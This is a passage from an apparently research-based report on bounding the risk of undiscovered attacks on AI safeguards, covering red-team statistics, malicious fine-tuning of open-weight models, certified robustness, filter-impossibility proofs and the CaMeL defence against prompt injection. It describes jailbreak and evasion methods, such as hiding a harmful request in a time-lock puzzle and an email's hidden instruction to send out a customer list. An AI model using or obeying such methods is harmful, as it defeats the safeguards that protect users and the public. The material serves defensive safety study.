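The limit can be very loose. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a hypothetical program in which, after 99 runs, four pieces of code have each been reached by only one run. The Good-Turing estimate is then 4%. The next run enters a rarely used part of the program and reaches about a thousand new pieces at once, so the estimated probability jumps to 1,021/100, or more than 1,000%. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one piece no other run reached, which gives 3%. On eight real programs, their method had a median error one-fifth as large as Good-Turing's.

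Larch would make the same mistake if a contractor found one trick and recorded 40 wordings of it as 40 techniques. Repeated answers to one prompt also overlap in what they reveal. Kaur corrects for this with an effective sample size,

n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. If Larch collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts and the correlation is 0.5, its 1,000 answers are worth only about 182 independent ones.

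### The cost of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries grow with effort, using more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. With 512 times as many machines, the time to expose a set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor.

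Their model explains the difference. If bug i has probability pᵢ of appearing on any one input, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = S − Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

where S is the total number of bugs. Some bugs in their tests appeared within 20 seconds on one machine in every run, while others never appeared in that time even with the largest number of machines. When the probabilities are spread evenly over many powers of two, each doubling of n uncovers about the same number of new bugs.

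Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 100 times as many and finds five critical bugs. They estimate that after Google fixes those, an attacker with 100 times that new total would find at most five more. They also estimate that an attacker with only twice that total would have about a 15% chance or less of finding one. The 15% figure seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which makes finding another bug roughly as likely as not.

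An attacker can find bugs the defender missed without testing more inputs than the defender did. In the same model, an attacker who independently draws n inputs finds, on average, S(2n) − S(n) bugs that the defender missed with n inputs, as many as the defender would have found by drawing another n. A defender who stops when each new bug takes many inputs to find can still lose to an attacker who draws the same number of inputs but happens to draw different ones.

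The results have limits even for fuzzing. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by compressing the timestamps of ordinary runs. On one program, libxml2, coverage unexpectedly rose late in the test. When they extended the campaign to three months, they found two straight-line phases with different slopes, so a forecast from the first would have missed the second.

### Overlap between two teams

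Capture-recapture is a way of counting animals that software engineers borrowed. A biologist marks the animals in one catch, releases them, and sees how many turn up in the next. In security testing, two teams search the same system separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are the same. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found a quarter of all flaws, and the total is

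20 × 15/5 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. This is one way to estimate the share of weaknesses found so far, which Bernstein's data on cryptographic designs left unknown. But the estimate is very sensitive to how many flaws were found by more than one team.

| Flaws found by both teams | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated number unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
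| 2 | 150 | 33 | 117 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The method assumes that the teams search independently. If both have read the same jailbreak forum, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimated total will be too low. AI red teams seem especially prone to this. *STAR* (2024) notes that red teamers with open-ended instructions tend to focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. Teams that divide up the work will find too few of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too high.

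The estimate is also biased downward when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has ten easy flaws that each team finds with 80% probability and 110 hard ones that each finds with 5% probability. Each team would find about 13.5 flaws on average, with about 6.7 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 27 flaws, with about seven unfound, when about 100 remain unfound.

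These problems showed up when engineers applied the method to software inspections, in which several people read the same document or code to look for faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that software work doesn't fully meet the assumptions and that the method therefore underestimates the remaining faults. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a "jackknife" estimate that allows for differences in difficulty. If Larch's ten contractors found 30 flaws between them, and only one contractor found each of 18 of these, the simplest jackknife estimate of the total is

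30 + 18 × 9/10 ≈ 46.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations of the method made the same recommendation, but that the field still needed experience of using it in practice. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that individual estimates can be extremely high or low, which makes it hard to know when to trust one.

### A falling rate of discovery

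Reliability growth models estimate how many flaws are left using only the dates of past discoveries. The tester fits a curve to the rate of discovery and extends it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) describes their main assumption, that people find the easy flaws early and only difficult ones soon remain.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tried seven such models on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Of the flaws already present in a 1998 release, researchers reported 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. Only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data acceptably. In this model, each discovery lowers the rate of further discoveries by the same percentage, so the total grows with the logarithm of time, much as it did in Böhme and Falk's experiments.

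The fitted model implied that the 87 old flaws researchers had found were 67.6% of the total, so about 42 would have remained. This estimate calls for caution because the expected number of discoveries has no upper limit in the usual form of Musa's model. Ozment and Schechter also had no data on how many people were looking, how skilled they were or how long they spent, so the rate of discovery could have fallen partly because people lost interest.

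Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, using different data, found no convincing decline for three of four operating systems, although Ozment and Schechter had better records of when each flaw entered the code. Rescorla also acknowledged that this method misses flaws still hidden when a study ends. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later counted 114 OpenBSD vulnerabilities found after Ozment and Schechter's study. They concluded that the system was still becoming more secure, but their count doesn't directly test the 67.6% estimate, which covers only the old code.

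### Firefox and a new kind of searcher

Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the Firefox browser, using 1,630 vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). It fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, about 20 times the 2025 average.

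The increase came mainly from AI models that look for a flaw and then build a test to prove it exists. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all fixed in a single release. The AI discoveries included a 20-year-old bug and another that fuzzers had missed for years. Only about 37 of April's 423 bugs came from fuzzing and other older techniques used inside Mozilla. A quite accurate forecast of what those older techniques would find could still have missed most of what the AI models found.

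Mozilla also put in much more effort, with over 100 people contributing code, so the jump doesn't reflect the new technique alone. Most of these bugs wouldn't be enough on their own to take over the browser, because an attacker usually has to combine several. Mozilla said in May that it hadn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and in November a different model found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

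Changes in record-keeping can also distort a growth model. Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory bugs under one public identifier and now publishes a separate advisory for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). A curve fitted to the number of identifiers would show a jump even if the rate of discovery hadn't changed.

### What AI red teams could learn

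Nobody seems to have published a Good-Turing or capture-recapture estimate from AI red-team results. The closest work is probably *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts Good-Turing to estimate how often a deployed machine learning system will meet conditions that its data barely cover in ordinary use, rather than under attack. Some red-team studies already collect relevant data. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many unique vulnerabilities its system finds per unit of time and how far they differ from known attacks. AI bug bounties could be another good source, since many strangers attack the same target and the organiser can see which of them find the same vulnerability.

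The data would need careful handling because the target keeps changing. If Larch blocks a technique as soon as one contractor reports it, nobody else can find it, so it will look rare. A red team should therefore attack a frozen copy of the model until the count is complete. Some fixes also block more attacks than others. After researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by one general route, Mozilla changed the design to close that route. AI models later tried it many times and failed, according to Mozilla's logs. Counting this change as one more fixed bug would have missed most of its value.

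Even a perfect count of discovered attacks reflects only what the searchers who produced it were likely to try. The contractors might not have tried the technique that broke Larch's chatbot in a million attempts, but the student who used it could do so every time. Attacks seen in the wild are biased in a different way, because attackers may hold back their best ones. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that when models are improving quickly and jailbreaks stay useful for a long time, an attacker gains by saving a good jailbreak for a more capable model. The developer's logs may then be missing the most valuable techniques.

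These estimates are more useful for showing that a red team stopped too early than for showing that it did enough. Suppose that, when Larch's campaign ends, 40 of 400 successes used a technique seen only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about one in ten of the next successes would use a new technique, so even the same contractors had plenty left to find. To calculate this, Larch has to record which technique each success used and who found it. Kaur's reporting template, which was designed for tests that found nothing, has no field for either.

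Larch could also have people and AI agents search separately, since they are less likely to share blind spots than two groups of contractors. If the people found 20 flaws, the agents found 15 and only two were the same, an estimated 117 flaws would remain unfound, and Larch should keep testing. If ten were the same, the estimate would fall to five, but it would be much less reliable because the agents may have learned their techniques from the same published jailbreaks as the people.

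## Can the worst case be bounded from above?

Counts of past discoveries can show that attacks are probably missing, but not how much damage the missing ones could do. An upper bound on W(B), the worst-case adversary's success rate, would show the most damage they could do. If Larch could prove that nobody within its threat model can get more than 5 of its 100 forbidden requests answered, it wouldn't matter how many techniques its contractors had missed. Developers look for such a bound either by testing with advantages that real attackers lack or by proving a limit mathematically.

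### Testers with extra advantages

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving red teams extra advantages, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the red team does. The developer can tell the testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosen the safeguards during the test. It can also give them access to the model's internals, exempt their accounts from bans or allow them more time.

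Suppose Larch's output filter scores each answer for danger from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. For the test, Larch raises the limit to 0.7. If every dangerous answer the red team obtains still scores above 0.7, a real attacker would have to lower the score by at least 0.2 more than the red team did to get past the 0.5 limit. This is a kind of security margin, although nobody knows how much work that further reduction would take.

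Let W⁺(B) be the success rate of the best possible attack by someone with the extra advantages. That attacker can always ignore the advantages, so W⁺(B) is at least as high as W(B). But the testers can only measure M⁺(B), the success rate of the best attack they can find, which may be well below W⁺(B). M⁺(B) is an upper bound on W(B) only if the advantages make up for everything the testers failed to think of.

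Some advantages are worth a great deal. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested four simple defences on a small Llama 3 model with 50 harmful requests. When they developed their attack on the undefended model, the defended versions still refused 98% to 100% of the requests. When they developed it on the complete defended system, the refusal rate fell to 0% for all four. (They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so not every answer was necessarily harmful.)

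Other advantages help an attacker less than they seem to. In the same study, the attack succeeded against one defence 88% of the time when it searched for words by trial and error. Its success rate fell to 43% when it also used the model's gradients, which only someone with internal access can calculate. In theory, more information can't hurt an attacker, but a particular attack may be poorly designed to use it.

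### Testing with no safeguards

The greatest advantage a developer can give testers is to switch off every safeguard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats dangerous capability tests as the special case of red teaming in which the developer does this. If the model still can't give dangerous help, the developer doesn't need a list of jailbreaks.

The testers must still find the model's best performance, a task called capability elicitation. They can write better prompts, give the model tools, let it compute for longer or fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). If they miss a technique, they can underestimate the model here too. DeepMind's plan cites researchers who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark up to 20-fold, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. There is always some way to improve a score further, so elicitation has no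 natural stopping point. The cautious choice would be to put in more and better work than any attacker would, but the plan describes this as probably excessive and doesn't specify how much is enough.

Developers therefore add buffers by acting before a model's scores reach the level they consider dangerous. Some define the buffer in months and others in "effective compute", which is the computing used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Buffers mainly leave time to prepare safeguards, because nobody can run the tests constantly, but they also allow for some ability that the tests failed to draw out.

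Suppose Larch considers a model dangerous if it can solve 40 of 100 test problems, and adds safeguards once a model solves 10. This buffer covers a fourfold improvement from better elicitation. It wouldn't cover a 20-fold improvement, which could take a model that solved only two problems to the dangerous level. To choose a sensible buffer, a developer needs to know how much elicitation has improved similar scores in the past.

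### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Testing without safeguards matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

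They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its general ability stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

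They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It never beat o3 in cybersecurity, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

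Testing only the released version would have been misleading. That version scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

These results are values of M⁺(B), so a better attacker might get more out of the model. To check, Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four percentage points. Letting many copies of the model vote on biology questions didn't help either. When several different methods all add very little, there is probably less left to find, though one company chose all the methods.

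An attacker could also restore the biology data that OpenAI had reduced before training. Indirect evidence suggests that this would help little, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that improving either might have raised the scores. They also estimate that the model would solve 75% of professional-level challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

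The evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six especially urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the margin was between the fine-tuned model and the danger level.

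METR also notes that attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed were outside the scope of its review. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which a less capable attacker could then use. The "worst case" was therefore the worst that OpenAI could produce when simulating one assumed attacker with the training methods of 2025. People who downloaded the model can also apply methods developed later.

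### When an advantage covers a missing idea

Testing with a safeguard switched off accounts for every way of getting past it, including ways nobody has thought of. If Larch tests with its output filter off, the red team doesn't need to find a way to evade the filter, because even a perfect evasion would achieve no more than having no filter. The result still doesn't account for new ways past refusal training, which was still in place during the test.

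Giving testers extra time and looser limits makes up for an attack idea they missed only if the idea would have helped them less than those advantages do. Detailed knowledge of a defence makes up for it only if the testers work out how to use that knowledge. Larch's red team could still have missed the student's method even with more time and a full description of the filter.

The advantages that cover the most ideas tend to produce the least useful bounds. If Larch's model knows toxic chemistry well and Larch switches off all the safeguards, the red team may get all 100 forbidden requests answered. The resulting upper bound of 100% is correct but adds nothing to what Larch already knew.

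Changing a model's internals is a compromise between removing its defences and attacking them from outside. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how well such changes substitute for prompts that testers haven't thought of. They took 65 versions of a small Llama 3 model, each trained to "unlearn" dangerous biology, and attacked every version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which alter the model's parameters or internal signals.

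Fine-tuning, the strongest kind of tampering, brought back at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks in 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack in only 60 versions. Fine-tuning thus failed as an upper bound in 7.7% of versions against the new attack, compared with 1.5% against the original five. Both percentages are rough, because most of the versions were snapshots from the same eight training runs.

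The method worked as well as it did because the knowledge was still in the model. One unlearning technique cut the score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester who used prompts alone would have thought the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66%. Any future prompt that reveals the knowledge has to draw on what is still in the model, which fine-tuning reaches directly.

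Tampering still isn't a guaranteed ceiling. On the original model, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack only 71%. Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across the 65 versions. This is a reason to trust the method, since an unseen attack may well exploit the same weaknesses as the known ones, but testers most need to worry about attacks that don't follow the pattern.

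### A proof that covers every small change

A certified bound is a proved limit on what any attack within a stated set can achieve. The standard example for image classifiers is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee of its kind for this method.

Any classifier f can be turned into a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, g takes many copies of x, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often to the noisy copies. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and let p_B be the probability for the runner-up, B.

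An attacker now changes the image by δ. The length of δ, d, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noisy copies formed a cloud centred on x, and the change moves the whole cloud a distance d. To find how far the attacker must move the cloud before B overtakes A, suppose the attacker could also choose f, as long as f still gave the probabilities p_A and p_B at x.

To hurt A as much as possible, the attacker would assign label A to the points that become least likely when the cloud moves. How much more or less likely a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ, and the points furthest behind lose the most. The worst region for A is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let t be the position along δ, measured from x. Before the attack, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the region with probability p_A is

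t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the attack, t has mean d, and the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

The best region for B is everything beyond a flat boundary on the other side, and by the same reasoning the probability of B rises to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ).

A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ. Solving for d shows that no attack can change the label if d is less than

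R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 each on the usual 0–255 scale.

The proof assumes nothing about how f works and needs no list of attacks. It also turns a question about the worst case into one about an average, which testers can estimate by random sampling. If all 1,000 noisy copies get label A, the rule of three puts p_A above 99.7% at 95% confidence, and R is about 1.37. With 100,000 copies, R would rise only to about 2.0, so extra sampling soon adds little.

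A larger σ increases the radius for the same probabilities but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported the following results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Length of the largest change allowed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy proved against every such change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
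| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because any longer change would fool some classifier with those probabilities. A stronger guarantee would need more information about f.

### Between the proof and the best attack

For a given model and set of allowed attacks, true robust accuracy lies between the proven accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack. If a proof covers 49% of images and the best attack leaves 60% correctly labelled, true robust accuracy is between 49% and 60%. Better proofs raise the lower bound, and better attacks reduce the upper bound. A score under AutoAttack gives only the upper bound.

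Chen and colleagues worked on both figures for language models, using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They applied smoothing to detectors that flag such requests. The smoothed detector checks many copies of a request, each with some tokens randomly masked or replaced, and flags the request if enough copies look harmful. A proof then gives a number of tokens that an attacker could change in any way without escaping detection.

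Chen and colleagues based the upper figure on human judgement rather than an attack. An attacker can always escape a sensible detector by changing so many important words that the request is no longer harmful. For each of 50 requests, they judged by hand how many tokens an attacker could change before the request stopped being harmful, and the average was 2.12.

| Model used as the detector | Proved, with masked tokens | Proved, with replaced tokens | Upper estimate |
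|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.12 |

The interval for GPT-4o is narrow, from about 2.0 to 2.1 tokens. It holds only if the detector stops flagging a request once people no longer consider it harmful. A detector that flags too much could exceed the upper estimate.

The detectors were also extremely sensitive. They flagged a request if the average danger score of its noisy copies was above 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. When Chen and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.1, the average certified radius fell to zero in the cases they examined. They used a million noisy copies per request to calculate the guarantees. If each copy counts as either harmful or harmless, a detector in daily use would need about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of detecting a rate of one in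 22,000. Few services could process that many copies of every message.

Without a proof, the interval can be very wide. Chen and colleagues also let an attack add 20 tokens to the end of each request. Llama-3-8B, defended by random token replacement, still refused 82% of the requests. They expect the true figure to be much lower, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and because randomness can confuse an attack's search without removing weaknesses. In a similar setting, their proof for a Llama-3-8B detector covered only 6.4 changed tokens on average, so the attack result is almost the only evidence at 20 tokens.

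### Why language has no natural "small change"

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount, so a limit on the size of the change defines a set of images that should all get the same label. Language has no similar measure, because changing one word can make a dangerous request harmless, while a request can keep its meaning even when every word is replaced.

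A limit on changed tokens includes some requests that a detector should treat differently from the original, so a certificate for a short request can't extend much beyond two tokens. The limit also excludes nearly all rewordings of the request. Larch's threat model lets an attacker type anything, so the proof covers only a tiny part of A(B). If the student's method rewrites the whole request, a guarantee against two changed tokens doesn't apply to it.

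The mismatch is worse for longer requests. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, people judged that the text could undergo 14.6 changes on average before it stopped being harmful, but the best certificate covered only 6.8. The random noise treats every word alike, so in a long text it often destroys the few words that show the intent. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning and adding noise according to each word's importance, but nobody has yet worked out how to prove tight guarantees that way.

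### What no filter can guarantee

A guarantee that a filter catches every harmful prompt, however the attacker words it, cannot hold for all language models if certain cryptographic tools exist. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

The main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computing to open, and adding more machines doesn't speed this up. The attacker puts a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. To hide it, the attacker uses a program that writes prompts by choosing randomly between possible next words, and replaces the random choices with the digits of the puzzle. The target model recovers the digits from the wording, opens the puzzle and obeys the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time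 to open the puzzle, and without opening it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Ball and colleagues consider the difference in speed realistic, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. They also prove versions in which the filter fails even if it runs much longer than the model, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to decrypt messages that the attacker encrypts with the model's public key. Such a model would in effect be helping the attacker, perhaps because somebody had tampered with it.

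Another theorem covers filters on the model's answers. For every language model there is a second model, about equally fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This matters only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Larch's forbidden chemistry is probably closer to being easy to recognise, since a filter can usually read any instructions a human could follow, unless the attacker asks the model to encode them.

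These theorems all prove that some troublesome model exists, but none shows that any current chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues admit that their models behave in contrived ways, but warn that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity to steal more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model goes further than the theorems do for any particular product. A developer could still prove something about its own filter and model, but the proof would have to use facts about that model, and hardly anyone yet knows enough about how large models work to supply them.

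### Limits on what an agent can do

A defence can work without recognising an attack if it makes the attack useless. This is most practical against prompt injection, where the attacker controls only the material an AI agent reads, not the user's instructions.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs sent them commands and customers' data in a single piece of text, so an attacker could type a command into a form meant for data. Engineers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. *StruQ* (2024) points out that language models have the same unsafe design and proposes the same separation. But StruQ relies on training the model to follow the separation, and it was one of the twelve defences that adaptive attacks later broke. To guarantee the separation, something other than the model has to enforce it.

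*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle behind such guarantees, which is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, so its designs limit what an agent can do.

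The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes it, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts information from it in a fixed format, but doesn't decide what the agent does. The system labels every piece of data with its origin and permitted uses. Before each action, ordinary software checks these labels against a set of rules.

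Suppose a Larch employee asks an agent to find the date of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. A model that never sees the email writes the agent's plan, which has two steps, reading the date and adding the event. The hidden instruction can't add a third step, whatever its wording. Larch can therefore conclude, without knowing any injection techniques, that the attacker's success rate for the action "send a file" is zero.

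The attacker can still affect the data that passes through the plan. A false date in the email would end up in the calendar if the rules allowed it. If the plan had included sending a file to an address taken from the email, the attacker could have supplied the address, and only the rules could have stopped the file from being sent. By default, CaMeL refuses any action that uses untrusted data, directly or indirectly. This is safe but limits what the agent can do. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks under the default policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face prompt injection. They suggest letting low-risk actions through more easily and asking the user to approve risky ones. They also caution that people who see too many warnings start to approve them without reading, in which case the guarantee depends on the user's attention.

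Information can also leak in ways that the rules don't cover. If a plan repeats a web request a secret number of times, anyone who can see the requests can count them and learn the number. Error messages and running times can reveal secrets too. Tallam and Miller also note that CaMeL doesn't check the text it shows the user, so the user could read a planted instruction in a summary and be persuaded to carry it out. The software that enforces the rules could also contain mistakes, so Tallam and Miller recommend a machine-checked proof that it works as intended. Such proofs already exist for some operating systems and compilers.

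CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the user's own request being trustworthy, so it does not protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Larch's chatbot has no tools and can do harm only through what it tells people, so CaMeL would have no actions to restrict.

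## How should a safety case discount measured robustness?

Nobody can yet prove a useful limit on what users can get a chatbot to say, so Larch has to argue from its red team's results. Its safety case needs a discount, an allowance for attacks the red team missed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues work through such an argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, using a hypothetical developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

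### From red-team hours to risk

The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests like those a real attacker would make. Each red teamer tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards).

Account bans need separate treatment, because a red teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have been banned, instead of banning them, and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust this estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't try. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. Clymer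 and colleagues think this extrapolation is difficult, so they recommend testing continuously during deployment, perhaps through a bug bounty.

The next step, the uplift model, turns time into harm. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

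R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards affect only p(t). Suppose an attacker would make Q requests a day to an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes time E(r). Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The same number of answers gives the same chance of success, but the attacker needs an extra E(r) to get them. The model's uplift is R with the guarded model minus R with no model.

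Suppose two people a year try to use Larch's chatbot to make a chemical weapon. Each needs answers to all 100 forbidden requests, at five a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Larch's red team took 60 days to get all 100 past the safeguards. Experts estimate how many attackers would keep going for a given time.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers willing to spend them | Expected successes a year |
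|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 200 | 1% | 0.002 |
| Safeguards as measured | 80 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Evasion twice as fast as measured | 50 | 15% | 0.03 |
| Evasion ten times as fast | 26 | 40% | 0.08 |
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.1 |

If the best possible attack is ten times as fast as the red team's, the risk is eight times the estimate and close to the risk with no safeguards. The size of this effect depends on the values in the third column, which are guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their version a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

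### The claims that carry the gap

The safety case deals with undiscovered attacks partly by claiming that red teamers are, on average, more competent than the attackers they stand in for. It defines those attackers as novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do poorly. It also tells them about the safeguards and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company.

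A red teamer chosen this way will probably outperform a novice who works alone. But once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, every novice can use it, even if an expert invented it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets if a novice could afford to. This covers jailbreaks that people publish or sell openly enough for the red team to find.

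The safety case also claims that the evaluation as a whole is conservative, meaning its errors tend to overstate the risk. For example, red teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Red teamers can also submit wrong answers without penalty, whereas wrong instructions would set a real attacker's project back.

One choice may have the opposite effect. In the test, the developer patches a jailbreak after three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, but in real use it patches only every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues justify this by assuming that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. But a novice with a new universal jailbreak could collect all the answers in one afternoon and save them for later.

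The boldest claim is that the risk would stay bounded for at least a month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. To support it, the developer simulates attackers who start at random times and a universal jailbreak that appears on a chosen day, after which the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. In the paper's example, the annual risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold because each attempt is slow. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, before the risk crosses that threshold.

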